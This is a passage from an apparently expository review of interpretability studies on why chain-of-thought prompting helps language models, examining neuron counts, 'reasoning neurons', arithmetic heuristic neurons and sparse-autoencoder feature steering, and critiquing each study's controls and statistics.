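If neurons have such specific jobs, it is more useful to know which ones change under a CoT prompt than how many are active. Two runs could each have 800,000 active neurons and share only some of them. The neurons that matter may also be few. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. That task is far simpler than a mathematics problem, but even if a few thousand neurons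 mattered for AQuA, a change in them could easily go unnoticed in a difference of 30,000.

Researchers can also count neurons by their effect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, another Goodfire study, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. At each token, they kept the most strongly activated 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, so strong negative values mattered as well as strong positive ones.

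The 7.8% figure leaves out one expert per layer that is always on. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons once that expert is included. The group also measured 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% at 270 million parameters to 21.5% at 27 billion, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The group presents these results as an objection to Cammarata, but they measure how many neurons a model needs, not how many jobs each one has.

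For chain-of-thought research, the method matters more than the dispute. About 35% of LLaMA3.1-70B's neurons had activations above zero, and if the model resembles the larger Gemma models, it could probably do without many of them. But removing them could seriously damage its arithmetic while raising loss on ordinary text only slightly, since most text contains no arithmetic. A better limit for this purpose would be a small drop in the probability of the correct answer.

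### Sparser representations on harder questions

Even a carefully measured difference in activity might reflect how hard the question is for the model. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder inputs lead to sparser representations. They studied the residual-stream vector $h$ after the last layer, at the final token of the prompt, and measured how much of its total squared size lies in the largest $k$% of its entries:

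$$S_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k\%} h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

For a vector with one entry of 3 and nine entries of 1, the top 10% is a single entry, and $S_{10} = 9/18 = 0.5$. For a vector with ten entries of 1, $S_{10} = 0.1$. Yang and colleagues' count would be ten in both cases, so a representation can become much sparser by the $S_{10}$ measure while the number of values above zero stays the same.

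In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose steadily over the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In a smaller Qwen model, it also rose as the number of options in multiple-choice questions increased from 10 to 15 and then 20. Sparsity also rose as contexts grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The pattern was clear only in averages over many questions, and it was strongest in the final layer.

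Jin and colleagues think familiarity is the cause. They trained a small transformer on an artificial set of facts and tracked the share of total squared size held by the top 5% of entries. That share rose from 0.275 to about 0.318 while the model was learning the basic structure, then fell back to 0.278 as training continued and accuracy stayed high. On this view, a model represents unfamiliar material with fewer entries than well-practised material.

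The result with extra options fits poorly with the amplifier reading. If a model engages features for every option, more options should spread the activity out, but activity in the last layer became more concentrated. This evidence is indirect because Jin and colleagues measured the residual stream, not the neurons, and their models answered without written steps. They avoided CoT because the patterns were noticeably less stable with it.

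It's also hard to say what their finding predicts for a step-by-step run. By the time the model reaches "The answer is", the steps have made the rest of the task easy, which should make the representation denser. The context is also longer, which should make it sparser, but a few sentences add little compared with the thousands of tokens in their experiment. A neuron count could change for either reason, and neither reason would explain how the model found the answer.

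### Counting on identical tokens

Pasting in the text, as in the controls described earlier, also removes the token-mix problem. For the lollipop problem, this takes five runs, all ending in the same three words:

| Run | Exemplars | Text between the question and "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answers only | None |
| B | Answers only | Jason had 20 and now has 12. 20 − 12 = 8. |
| C | With steps | None |
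| D | With steps | Jason had 20 and now has 12. 20 − 12 = 8. |
| E | With steps | Olivia had 30 and now has 21. 30 − 21 = 9. |

Runs B and D contain the same solution, so each solution token in one run can be compared with the same token in the other. This makes it fair to average over the solution, and any difference comes from the exemplars. The exemplars with steps are longer, which moves everything after them to later positions, and some neurons respond mainly to position. Adding unrelated text before the shorter exemplars would align the positions.

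The experimenter compares D with C at the word "is" to measure the effect of the written steps. Run E shows how much of the difference comes from having some worked solution in the context. A difference between D and E depends on the content of the steps, though it may only reflect the model preparing to copy an 8 instead of a 9. Repeating the comparison on many problems with different answers would average out the effect of particular digits.

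At each position, the experimenter should record every neuron's gate value and signed product, then multiply the product's absolute value by the length of the neuron's output vector to get the size of the neuron's contribution. The experimenter should also keep the zero-threshold count to compare with the published figures. Repeating the experiment with answer options after the question would test the pruner and amplifier interpretations on the same arithmetic. The unit of analysis should be the question, because the hundreds of tokens in one solution aren't independent observations.

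If neuron activity is the same in B and D throughout the solution, the exemplars affect the neurons mainly by getting the model to write different words. If some neurons differ consistently between B and D, the experimenter can test whether disabling those neurons lowers accuracy.

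## Finding neurons that promote arithmetic and logical words, and disabling them

Experimenters can't use total counts like those of Yang and colleagues to choose which neurons to disable when testing the neuron account. In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) chose neurons by the words each one makes more likely, then corrupted those neurons and measured how many GSM8K problems the model could still solve.

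### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

The output of a feed-forward layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions:

$$f = \sum_i m_i v_i .$$

Here $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its output vector, a column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this sum to work out how a single neuron changes the next-token probabilities. The neuron's score for token $w$ is $u_w \cdot v_i$, where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding vector. Sorting the vocabulary by score shows which tokens the neuron promotes. The list depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input.

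Ignoring normalisation and later layers, the neuron multiplies the ratio of the probabilities of any two tokens $a$ and $b$ by

$$\exp\big(m_i\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot v_i\big).$$

Suppose a neuron's score is 0.6 for "−" and 0.1 for "+". An activation of 2 multiplies the probability of "−" relative to "+" by about 2.7, and an activation of −2 divides it by the same factor.

Geva and colleagues had graduate students read the 30 tokens that each of a sample of neurons promoted most, and look for patterns covering at least four of the tokens. One neuron in GPT-2 promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". In a model trained on Wikipedia, 55.1% of the tokens fitted some concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. The students evidently found some patterns in noise, and most of GPT-2's promoted tokens fitted no concept. But the lists predict behaviour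 to some extent. When Geva and colleagues took ten neurons that promoted harmless words and held their activations at a high value, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%.

Like the logit lens, the projection may be unreliable in early layers. This may affect neurons less than the residual stream, because Shone and Dunlap used a different lens and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The list of promoted tokens still shows only the neuron's direct effect on the output. If a neuron matters mainly because later neurons respond to it, we may learn nothing about its role from the tokens it promotes.

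### How Rai and Yao chose 113 neurons

Rai and Yao searched Llama2-7B for neurons related to seven concepts:

1. They ran the model on 20 GSM8K problems and recorded the most strongly activated neurons in each layer at each generated token.
2. For each concept, they kept neurons whose 20 most promoted tokens included at least two "seed" words. For addition, the seeds were "add", "addition", "+", "sum" and "plus".
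3. They showed GPT-4 the promoted tokens and asked whether the neuron promoted the concept.

After about 1,300 queries to GPT-4, they had 113 neurons out of the model's 352,256. (The counts they list by concept add up to 112.)

| Concept | Neurons | Tokens that one of them promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical connectors | 65 | therefore, accordingly, donc |
| Addition | 18 | added, addition, add |
| Calculation | 14 | equation, formula, diagram |
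| Equality | 6 | identical, difference, equal |
| Multiplication | 5 | double, multiply |
| Subtraction | 2 | −=, −, minus |
| Division | 2 | div, divided, ÷ |

Rai and Yao call these "reasoning neurons", but the labels are imprecise. One "addition" neuron promotes "+" and "plus" but also "&", "and" and the Chinese and Japanese equivalents of "and", so it may have as much to do with joining nouns as with adding numbers. The seeds for logical connectors include "first", "then" and "next", which are common in any narrative. Because none of the seeds is a number, the search was better suited to finding neurons that help the model write the minus sign in "20 − 12 = 8", and was unlikely to find the ones that produce the 8.

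### What happened when they added noise

Rai and Yao corrupted the 113 neurons by adding random noise to their output vectors. With eight CoT exemplars, the model's accuracy on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions fell from 16.83% to 4.54%. Corrupting 113 random neurons in the same way lowered it to 11.37%.

The random neurons aren't a well-matched control. The layer multiplies each output vector, including the noise, by the neuron's activation, so strongly active neurons add more noise to the residual stream. Rai and Yao picked their neurons from the most active ones. With the ordinary CoT prompt, the chosen neurons had an average activation of 2.51, compared with 1.15 for the random ones, so the same noise would have had about twice the effect. A better control would use neurons that are just as active but promote unrelated words.

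Even with a perfect control, the result would be ambiguous. More than half of the corrupted neurons promote connecting words, and a model that can't use "then" and "so" properly may produce broken text even if it can still reason. Rai and Yao also didn't test how corrupting the neurons affects direct answers. The neurons could explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting only if corrupting them hurt step-by-step answers more than direct ones. If it hurt both equally, the neurons would be for arithmetic or English in general.

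The method also failed on a newer model, Llama3-8B. Rai and Yao found 112 neurons for the same concepts, but adding a little noise to only 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23% to below 2%. They think the noise pushed the activations outside the range that occurred in training. Because adding noise to random neurons did so much damage, the experiment can't show whether the 112 neurons have any special role.

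Removing neurons without adding noise can also make a language model collapse. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking certain critical neurons one at a time had little effect, but masking the whole set reduced the scores of 70-billion-parameter models to zero on every task tested. An ablation study of arithmetic should therefore include an unrelated task to check that the model can still do something else, but Rai and Yao tested only GSM8K.

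Their other evidence for the importance of these neurons is a correlation across four zero-shot prompts:

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Break this down" | 11.06% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 7.05% |
| An instruction recommending a little arithmetic and a logical approach | 5.83% |
| An instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step | 4.47% |

The chosen neurons activated more strongly under the more accurate prompts. A count of reasoning words in the output showed no such pattern, which suggests that the activations contain information that a word count misses. But with four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. It is also unclear whether stronger activation improves accuracy, since a model that is reasoning correctly may write more equations and so activate these neurons more often.

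### Altered exemplars and neuron activity

Rai and Yao then used the neurons to explain why some changes to the exemplars hurt accuracy and others don't. Earlier studies had examined this question only through the model's answers. Rai and Yao counted a neuron as active at a token if its activation was among the ten largest in its layer, and added up the activations of the chosen neurons over the whole prompt.

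| Exemplars | Accuracy | Activations | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CoT | 16.83% | 1,119 | 2.51 |
| Without equations | 12.58% | 842 | 2.29 |
| Without text | 13.41% | 783 | 2.62 |
| Addition problems only | 13.26% | 1,350 | 2.65 |
| Multiplication problems only | 13.13% | 1,051 | 2.17 |
| Wrong results, such as 21 − 15 = 1 | 16.45% | 1,139 | 2.47 |
| Names as results, such as 21 − 15 = Dawson | 7.58% | 1,087 | 2.50 |

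In the lollipop exemplar, the version without equations reads "So he gave Denny 8 lollipops", and the version without text reads "20 − 12 = 8. The answer is 8." Removing either equations or text reduced the number of activations and lowered accuracy. Rai and Yao conclude that both matter because they activate the reasoning neurons.

Much of this pattern comes from prompt length, because the counts cover the tokens the model reads, not those it writes. The full set of exemplars has about 520 words and symbols, and the set without text has about 290. These neurons were therefore active 2.1 times per word or symbol with the full set and 2.7 times without the text, even though accuracy was lower without it. Without equations, the rate was about 1.8, which isn't surprising because a neuron that promotes "+" has fewer occasions to be active in a prompt with no plus signs.

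The total number of activations is also only weakly correlated with accuracy across all seven prompts (0.12). The addition-only exemplars produced the most activations but below-average accuracy. Rai and Yao explain the addition-only and multiplication-only results as a bias towards particular operations. The multiplication-only exemplars fit this explanation, because they activated multiplication neurons 229 times, compared with 98 for the full set. The addition-only exemplars fit it less well, because they also increased the activations of multiplication neurons, to 173.

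When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh gave PaLM exemplars containing only equations, with each solution's equations merged into one, its accuracy did not improve. Rai and Yao kept the equations separate, and Llama2-7B's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. The models and prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that writing intermediate results matters more than the words around them.

### Wrong numbers and names as results

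Putting wrong results in the exemplars had little effect on accuracy or on the activity of the chosen neurons. Using names as the results cut accuracy by more than half, but the neurons were about as active as before, so their activity can't explain the drop in accuracy.

To find a difference, Rai and Yao looked at all the neurons, not just the 113, at the positions where they had changed the results. They compared the ten most active neurons in each layer with the ten most active for the original exemplars. The overlap averaged 63.05% when they had replaced the results with wrong numbers and 14.91% when they had replaced them with names. They take this to mean that prompts with similar effects on accuracy also produce similar updates inside the model.

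But the input at those positions is a number in one case and a name in the other, so we would expect "1" and "6" to activate many of the same neurons and "Dawson" to activate different ones, whatever effect they have on the answer. Greek letters would make a good control, since Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that replacing numbers with them barely affected PaLM. If Greek letters also gave a low overlap in a model that still answered well, overlap at the changed token would not explain accuracy. Comparing the neurons at a later word that is the same in every prompt would also be more informative.

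The model's outputs suggest a simpler explanation. After exemplars with names, the model wrote that a woman with 16 eggs who eats three has "16 − 3 = Dylan" eggs left. It then wrote "Dylan − 4 = Dylan" and answered "Dylan". The operations are sensible and use the right words, which may be why the chosen neurons were as active as usual. But the model never wrote down 13, so later steps had no number to work with. This fits the computation-and-memory account well.

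Rai and Yao conclude that the activation of reasoning neurons is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning. The exemplars with names show that it isn't sufficient, because accuracy was poor despite normal activity. But "necessary" is too strong, given the problems with the noise experiment and the 60 questions the model still solved. They also didn't test whether activating the neurons in a direct-answer run would raise accuracy.

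### The neurons that calculate the result

Later studies of arithmetic used stronger models and less disruptive interventions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama3-8B problems such as "226 − 68 =", whose answers are single tokens. They used activation patching on one neuron at a time, replacing its value with the one it had on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Because the model itself produces each replacement value, the kind of collapse that Rai and Yao saw is less likely.

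In the second half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the correct answers when the other neurons in those layers were fixed at their average values. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is most active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it promotes numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular digits. When the answer is 158, each neuron whose rule applies raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely token. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

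Some of the neurons respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem, and their output vectors often don't promote possible answers. These neurons seem to prepare information for later layers, so a search based on promoted words would miss them. Early layers also contain important neurons. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) reports that disabling 10,426 selected neurons in early layers reduced accuracy on one-digit division by 82.1%, compared with 5.1% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

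*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found more structure than a loose collection of rules, identifying largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer. When the researchers copied the activations of the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, the model answered 573. In Llama3-8B, this kind of swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of addition problems for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. However, the groups together included about 60% of the neurons in a layer on average, and the main experiments used only sums without carrying.

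In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across all three formats. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the performance, and removing them reduced it far more than removing random neurons.

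Naganna and colleagues also took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the errors, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They infer that the model fails because it activates the right neurons incorrectly, not because it uses different ones. However, these neurons lie in the layers where the answer forms, so copying their activations may just copy the answer. Copying activations from a problem with different numbers would help to test this. If the model then gave the answer to that other problem, the activations would be supplying a result rather than repairing the calculation.

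Calculating a number and copying one appear to use partly different neurons. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment on GPT-J that treated each entry of a feed-forward layer's output as a neuron. Half of the 400 most important neurons were the same for sums written in digits and sums written in words. Only 22% to 23% were the same for sums and for retrieving a number from the text, compared with about 10% by chance. A study that averages over a whole solution would mix calculating with copying, since the model may only copy the final answer from its earlier steps.

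All these experiments used calculations with one operation, which recent models can often do without written steps. The results make it plausible that the same neurons do the arithmetic with and without CoT prompting, and that the prompting helps by giving these neurons one operation at a time. Testing this would require disabling the shared neurons on multi-step problems in both conditions.

### Choosing neurons by whether the answer was right

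In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by their activations rather than by the words they promote. They sampled correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems from Qwen3 models and looked for neurons whose average activation was positive in one group and negative in the other. During generation, they shifted these neurons' activations towards the values typical of correct solutions, but only when a classifier predicted that the model would fail.

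Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose on all ten mathematics and coding benchmarks. The largest gains were on AIME problems, from 47.83% to 60.87% on the 2024 set and from 40.91% to 54.55% on the 2025 set. These percentages correspond to only 23 and 22 questions, so each gain is three more correct answers. On GSM8K, the gain was 0.76 points. Steering random neurons lowered accuracy, so the gains don't seem to come from disturbing the model in general. They also don't seem specific to arithmetic, because neurons chosen using AIME problems also helped with code.

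Dong and colleagues' experiment tests whether changing neuron activity can improve answers more directly than Rai and Yao's, which could only make them worse. But Dong and colleagues compared good step-by-step solutions with bad ones, rather than with direct answers. The neurons they identified may make written reasoning more reliable without explaining why a CoT prompt raises accuracy.

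## Finding and switching on the internal features that start step-by-step answering

Dong and colleagues looked for neurons that separate good step-by-step solutions from bad ones. To explain the effect of the CoT prompt itself, an experimenter has to find something that differs between step-by-step and direct-answer runs, then switch it on in a direct-answer run. *How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) and *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) both tried this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into learned features.

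### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on a language model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

$h$ is usually a residual-stream vector at one token, $z$ is the list of feature activations, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. Each feature has a fixed direction, given by its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder's output $\hat h$ is an approximate copy of $h$, formed by summing these directions weighted by their activations and adding a constant. There are far more features than entries in $h$. For example, *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 65,536 features for vectors of 4,096 entries.

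Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from only a few of them. Suppose a vector contains one feature at a strength of 3 and $\lambda$ is 1. Setting $z = 3$ copies the vector perfectly at a loss of 3, but $z = 2.5$ has a lower loss, $0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75$. At a strength of 0.4, the loss is lowest at $z = 0$. If the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty lowers every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets any weaker than that to zero. A top-K SAE avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest activations.

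Many SAE features seem to stand for a single recognisable concept, which makes them attractive for experiments. But an SAE never reproduces the model's activations exactly, and unlike neurons, its features aren't fixed parts of the model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which only about 30% of the features in large SAEs matched after retraining on the same data with a different random seed.

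### Swapping features in two Pythia models

Chen and colleagues used GSM8K problems and two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, named for their parameter counts. Their CoT prompt put three worked exemplars before the question, and their direct prompt contained only the question. They took the residual-stream vector in layer 2 at the last token of each prompt and encoded both vectors. Then they overwrote a set $S$ of the direct run's features with the values from the step-by-step run:

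$$z_{\text{patch}}[S] = z_{\text{CoT}}[S], \qquad z_{\text{patch}}[\text{rest}] = z_{\text{direct}}[\text{rest}].$$

The decoder turned the result back into an activation, and the model continued from there. The outcome measure was the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

In the larger model, swapping the two features that differed most raised this log-probability by more than 2.5 with one size of SAE and more than 3.2 with another. Swapping more features reduced the gain slightly. In the smaller model, swapping features did not reliably help, and with one SAE the log-probability fell by about 8 as the number of swapped features grew. Chen and colleagues conclude that CoT prompting produces useful features only in a large enough model.

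If the logarithms are natural, a gain of 3.2 makes the correct answer about 25 times as likely. The published results give only changes in log-probability, without starting values or accuracy, and an answer that starts at 1 in 10,000 would still rise only to 1 in 400. Models of this size may not benefit from CoT prompting. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found gains only at around 100 billion parameters.

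Randomly chosen features often worked better than the features that differed most. As an example, Chen and colleagues give an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3, apparently in the same units. They suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. However, they describe sampling from the whole dictionary, which has at least 10,240 features in the larger model. If 100 of these were active, a random set of 20 would usually contain none of them, and swapping zeros for zeros changes nothing. The gain may then come from a side effect. The procedure replaces the original activation with the SAE's imperfect copy, and this could change the answer's probability by itself. Running the procedure with no features swapped would show how much. (Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues describe the random features as activated by CoT, in which case the problem is less serious.)

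The group also trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of prompt. Feature 500 in one dictionary may be unrelated to feature 500 in the other, so copying values between them by feature number could be close to adding noise. The input was also limited to 256 tokens, and three worked exemplars and a question can easily be longer. If the software cut off the end, the "last token" would come from the middle of the question or even from an exemplar.

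Even a flawless feature swap could raise the correct answer's probability without helping the model solve the problem. The direct prompt has no exemplars, so features copied from the chain-of-thought run may make numbers in general more likely. To test for this, researchers could check whether the swap raises a wrong number's probability as much as the correct one's, or whether features copied from an unrelated problem have the same effect.

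Chen and colleagues also found that more entries of the residual stream were close to zero under the CoT prompt, especially in the larger model. This agrees with the lower neuron counts that Yang and colleagues reported in 2025. But the difference may partly reflect prompt length, because the CoT prompt had three more exemplars and Jin and colleagues found sparser representations in longer contexts, although their contexts were much longer and the finding was for the last layer. In the larger model, features learned under CoT scored higher for interpretability, 0.056 against −0.013. The score is the correlation between a feature's real activations and those that another model predicts from a description of it, so even at 0.056 the descriptions predicted almost nothing.

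Chen and colleagues conclude from the swaps, the sparsity and these scores that CoT prompting makes the larger model's reasoning more faithful. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. They intervene at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any steps, so the intervention can't test whether the steps are faithful. Sparsity doesn't show this either, because a model could compute its answer with few active features and write steps unrelated to that computation.

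### Steering one feature at the first token

He and colleagues used a cleaner design. Their two prompts contain no exemplars and differ only in the instructions, one asking for the answer without explanation and the other for numbered steps. They chose features in two stages:

1. They ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions under both prompts, recorded the features at the point where the model chooses its first output token, and kept those whose average activation differed most, $\Delta_k = \bar z_k^{\text{CoT}} - \bar z_k^{\text{direct}}$.
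2. They steered each candidate separately on training questions and kept those that consistently helped.

To steer a feature, they raised its value $z_k$ and added only the resulting change in the SAE's copy to the model's activation:

$$h' = h + (\hat h_{\text{steered}} - \hat h).$$

The copying error appears in both terms and cancels, which avoids the side effect in the Pythia experiment. They did this once, at the first output token, and then let the model continue normally. The GSM8K results were:

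| Model | Features steered | Direct | Direct + steering | CoT | Average tokens (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 17 / 83 / 234 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 12 / 53 / 268 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 14 / 357 / 400 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 32 / 141 / 421 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 6 / 243 / 193 |
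| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 5 / 101 / 181 |

In LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering one feature recovered 89% of the gain from the CoT prompt. Steering random features from the same layer gave an average accuracy of 26.1% over ten runs, so the effect is specific to the chosen feature. The effect also depends on timing, since accuracy quickly fell back towards the direct-answer level when He and colleagues steered the feature a few tokens later.

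They interpret this as evidence of a latent reasoning mode that a CoT prompt can activate but doesn't create. That may be right, but the steered model still writes out steps. Its output grows from 17 tokens to 83, and in an example from the same model, the most likely first token changes from a number or a dollar sign to "Let", which often begins a worked solution. The feature can therefore trigger step-by-step answering without an instruction to write steps, but there is no evidence here that the model can do without the steps. Wang and Zhou got a similar effect without changing the activations, by starting replies with less likely first tokens.

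We could test whether the feature does anything besides start the step-by-step text. One run would steer the feature and then put "The answer is" after the question, leaving the model no room for steps. If accuracy stayed near 24.5%, the feature would work only through the text. Another run would leave the activations alone and make the reply begin with "Let". If that gave the full 73.3%, changing the first word would be enough. Steering might do more than that, because attention heads at later tokens can still read from the steered position.

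The steered LLaMA models also write much less than they do with the CoT prompt. He and colleagues suggest that the feature may separate reasoning from putting it into words. A more ordinary explanation is that the CoT prompt instructs the model to analyse the information, deduce intermediate conclusions and finalise the answer, while the steered model is still instructed to give no explanation. Gemma-3-4B, however, writes more when steered than when prompted.

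The CoT prompt probably doesn't work through this feature most of the time. On 200 GSM8K problems, the feature's highest activation over the first 20 tokens averaged 0.10 with the CoT prompt and 0.01 with the direct one. The standard deviation with the CoT prompt was 0.41. A feature that reached about 1.8 in 6% of the runs and stayed at zero in the rest would produce this average and standard deviation. The feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.14 with the type of prompt and none with whether the answer was right. So activating the feature is enough to start the steps, but the prompt must usually start them some other way.

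An SAE may not be necessary to find such a trigger. As a baseline, He and colleagues averaged the difference between the two prompts' residual-stream vectors and added this "dense" vector at the first token. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 68.4% accuracy, five points below its result with the SAE feature. The dense vector did much worse in the other two models, raising Gemma-3-4B from 8.4% to 16.2% and leaving Qwen3-4B at 34.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because they selected its features by their effect on accuracy but tuned only the strength of the dense vector.

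### Outputs that stop near 512 tokens

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the CoT prompt seems to do harm:

| Model | Direct | CoT | Average CoT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 41.9% | 19.7% | 495 ± 41 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8% | 18.8% | 510 ± 12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7% | 15.6% | 508 ± 18 |

A model that reasons badly should still do about as well as guessing, which would give 25%, and its solutions should vary in length. Nearly all the outputs stopped around 510 tokens, which suggests that the software cut them off at 512, often before the model had given an answer. He and colleagues don't state a limit. They attribute the results to GPQA's weak reliance on multi-step reasoning, but a result in their appendix supports truncation. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 3,500 tokens on GPQA and scored 42.9% with CoT, against 34.3% for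 direct answers.

The same 512-token limit probably affected some GSM8K runs. Qwen3-4B's CoT solutions averaged 421 tokens with a standard deviation of 101, so a fair number would have reached the limit, making the model's 61.1% CoT accuracy too low. Steering may match the CoT prompt in the Qwen models partly because steered solutions are shorter and more often finish. The LLaMA-3.1-8B result is less likely to be affected, because its CoT solutions averaged 234 tokens with a standard deviation of 70, so few could have come close to the limit.

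### Suppressing the features under a CoT prompt

He and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving Qwen3-4B the CoT prompt and subtracting the contributions of its top 25 reasoning-related features at every token, including those of the prompt. GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average output grew from 421 to 479 tokens. They conclude that the features contribute to reliable reasoning and that long outputs alone aren't enough.

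The effect of suppression looks more like general damage than a return to direct answering. If suppression only removed the trigger, we would expect short answers and an accuracy of about 34.5%, the direct-answer level. The model instead kept writing and scored far lower. On the logical puzzles that He and colleagues took from BIG-Bench Hard, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, also well below the 83.2% for direct answers. The GSM8K outputs averaged 479 tokens, so many may also have reached the limit without giving an answer.

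He and colleagues report no control with random features for the suppression. Their random control covers steering at one token, and subtracting 25 features at every token is a much larger disturbance, so that control can't be used for both. A proper control would subtract 25 other equally active features, keeping the total size of the subtraction the same. Suppressing the original 25 in direct-answer runs would also help. If accuracy collapsed there too, the features would be doing something more general than step-by-step reasoning.

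### Whether the features respond to reasoning or to words

A feature that separates step-by-step runs from direct ones may respond only to words typical of step-by-step answers, such as "first" and "therefore". He et al. tested this with a "pseudo-CoT" prompt, an instruction to restate the problem in a step-by-step format using such words but do no calculation before giving the answer. The feature was even less active with this prompt than with the direct one. Prompts with no request for steps, such as "Think carefully before answering", also activated it, sometimes more strongly than the CoT prompt did.

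These results make it unlikely that the feature merely responds to the phrase "step by step" or to a step-like layout. He and colleagues conclude that it is linked to reasoning computation. But a restatement may also begin with different words from a solution. If the feature just makes the model open with "Let", it would be active before a solution and inactive before a restatement that starts with "First". Projecting the feature's direction onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons, would show which opening words it promotes.

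Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the penalty in the loss makes SAEs prone to pick up words of this kind. Suppose that in typical reasoning text, the word "wait" contributes a strength of 1 in one direction, while everything else about the reasoning varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions, with a strength of about 0.1 in each. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the penalty removes activations below 0.2 and lowers the others by 0.2. The word keeps a strength of 0.8, while the other 100 directions together keep at most about 5% of their squared size. The SAE will therefore have a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the reasoning that goes with it. This simplified model doesn't prove that real reasoning is spread out in this way.

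The group then tested real features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, found the words that activated each feature most, and inserted a few of those words into the web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active. That range includes small effects, and the group counted the strongest effect from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

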